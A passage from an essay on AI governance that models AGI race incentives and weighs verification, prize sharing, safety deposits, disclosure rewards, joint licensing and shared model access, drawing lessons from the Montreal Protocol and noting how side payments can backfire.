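Tan expects verification to help early on, because a leader that can see its rival is years from deployment has no reason to rush. But near the end, a lagging side can see from the same information that it is about to lose everything, and it may deploy an unsafe system first. Tan doesn't derive this argument from the equations, but it agrees with Emery-Xu and colleagues' result that rivals who learn they are close may drop their precautions. Under an architecture limit, this rush could begin when inspectors report that a rival has a forbidden design almost ready.

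For this reason, Tan proposes combining verification with prize sharing, for instance through a treaty that redistributes the profits from AGI. In the example above, the share promised to the second side changes the value at which either side deploys as follows:

| Share for the second side | Either side deploys when V reaches |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 |
| 40% | 6.25 |
| 44.4% | 11.25 |

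A token share would therefore achieve little. The share that makes both sides wait until deployment is worth the risk to them jointly is

S = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D]

The share of the prize that the winner of the race would have to give up approaches one half as the expected damage grows.

Tan also suggests a deposit that a developer would lose if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. Tan calculates that the deposit would have to be twice the damage, or 40 in the example, and accepts that nobody could pay this for a global catastrophe. But in Tan's formula, the developer loses the deposit only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe. If the developer were certain to lose it for any uncertified deployment, as Tan proposes, a deposit of 8 would be enough.

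Prize sharing could matter as much for companies as for states. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete for a commercial prize worth half of the total value at stake. Each spends 50% of its computing power on making AI more capable, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If the prize is only a quarter of the total, that spending falls to about 8% and the risk to 49%. If arriving early no longer affects who wins, the risk falls to 12%, compared with 6% under a common limit on research. This last change therefore achieves 91% of the risk reduction that a common limit would, but that share falls to 69% in a less dangerous race where the starting risk is 25%.

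Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026. The companies promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, so in Gan's model it leaves the reward for speed unchanged. If the audits led every company to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the companies in the model would also race faster, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%.

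### What the Montreal Protocol paid for

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known treaty to combine payments with penalties for staying out. The 1987 text gave developing countries ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the restricted chemicals per person a year. China and India still didn't join. In 1990 the members created a fund, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if those two countries took part. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

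The fund covers the extra cost of switching to substitutes, such as replacing factory equipment. Richer members have paid in more than $4 billion since 1991. The fund later released much of its money in installments as countries met agreed cuts, so a country that fell behind could lose the next payment.

Members also had to stop importing the main restricted chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting those chemicals to them in 1993. By 2009 every country in the United Nations had joined.

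The comparison with AI is weakest on cost. A factory that had switched to substitutes had little reason to return to the old chemicals, but a developer that gives up a much better architecture keeps losing out for as long as it complies. The fund could also calculate the price of new machinery, but nobody can reliably price a strategic advantage. Anthropic alone spends roughly twice as much on computing in one quarter as rich countries have given the fund in more than three decades.

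Secret production of a banned gas is also easier to detect than a secret AI architecture, because the gas escapes into the air, where scientists can measure it, while the architecture leaves no comparable trace. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years. The next year, another team traced at least 40% of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

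### Paying for discoveries instead of restraint

Payments under an architecture limit could go to whoever finds a forbidden design and reports it instead of using it. If a country expects to gain 0.26 units from secret use, as in the deposit example, a guaranteed reward of 0.26 for reporting the design would match that gain. A deposit of 1.3 has the same effect on a party deciding whether to cheat, but it costs its owner little if everyone complies, while somebody has to pay a reward for every discovery.

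Automated search could make a fixed reward for each forbidden design very expensive, because the reward would pay developers to look for more. One such search, ASI-Arch, found 1,350 designs that beat its baseline. A United Nations program created a similar incentive by giving carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that forms when factories make a common coolant. Some factories appear to have produced more of the gas in order to destroy it, and the European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

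A treaty could limit the problem by paying only for important designs found by accident during a registered search for permitted ones, and by paying only the first developer to report each design. Rivals with similar tools may find the same design within weeks. If a rival reported it first, a developer that had kept quiet would lose the reward, and inspectors would know what to look for in its code.

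A reward for disclosure has to compete with the value of winning. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) finds that very strong rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing intermediate discoveries. Strong prior-use rights, which let a firm keep using its secret invention even after somebody else patents it, can have the same effect. An architecture treaty should therefore not let a company keep using a forbidden design merely because it had the design before another company reported it.

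Under joint licensing, a developer that discovered a new design would hand it to an independent laboratory. If the design passed safety tests, every member could use it by paying the developer a fee, so the developer would have a reason to help make it safe. The American carmakers' pact shows why the fee matters. Its members shared patents for free, so they had little reason to invent anything.

Licensing works least well for designs that are unlikely to pass, which are the ones the limit is mainly meant to stop. If a design has a 50% chance of passing, the discoverer needs a fee of 0.52 units to match an expected gain of 0.26 units from secret use. If the chance is 10%, the fee would have to be 2.6 units, which is more than the whole agreement is worth to the discoverer.

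Developers might also be selective about what they submit. According to *Share to Scare* (Jansen, 2026), a firm that shares an efficient technology strengthens its competitor, but also shows the competitor that it is stronger than expected. The incentive to share is greatest for technologies of intermediate quality. If AI companies behaved the same way, they would voluntarily license some good designs and might keep the best.

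Members could instead share access to the finished models. A developer whose design had passed the tests would run the model on its own computers, and other members would send it questions without seeing how it worked. Stafford and Trager mention this as another way for a leader to compensate a laggard. This arrangement reveals fewer secrets than a license, but the owner can cut off access at any time. The laggard would also fall behind in its own research, so the arrangement could break down in the same way as cash payments. Keeping copies of the model in data centres that both sides controlled would make the promise of access more reliable but increase the risk of theft.

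### How payments can backfire

A payment can finance the research it is meant to prevent. Even if a government spends the money on hospitals, it can move some of its own budget from hospitals to a secret laboratory. Shared technology is harder to divert if it has a narrow use, but a better permitted architecture is useful for almost any AI research, including the search for a prohibited one. Paying in installments limits the loss only if monitoring is good enough to uncover such a laboratory, because otherwise the payments continue.

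Payments can also reward threats to cheat. If a side payment depends on how much a party could gain by cheating, the party can ask for more after it has prepared to cheat. A government might start a program on forbidden designs mainly to be paid for closing it. The Montreal Protocol partly avoided this problem by using a fixed limit on consumption of ozone-depleting substances per person to decide which countries qualified for help. A similar rule for AI, based on population or income, would be harder to exploit, but it would send much of the money to countries that could never build a dangerous model and might not reduce the strongest incentives to cheat.

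Prize sharing also depends on a promise that the winner may later be able to break. If AGI gives one side the decisive control that Tan assumes, no court or rival could force it to share. Suppose each side in Tan's example promises the other half the prize, but both see only a 50% chance that the winner will keep its word. The promise is then worth no more than a guaranteed 25% share, and they deploy when V reaches 2.5 instead of waiting.

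The leader could make the promise more believable by handing over part of the benefit before the race ends, as in Stafford and Trager's bargain. Money and company shares do little to help a rival's research directly, but a state with decisive control could seize them. The state couldn't take back knowledge of how to build better AI, but that knowledge would also help the rival most if the agreement failed.
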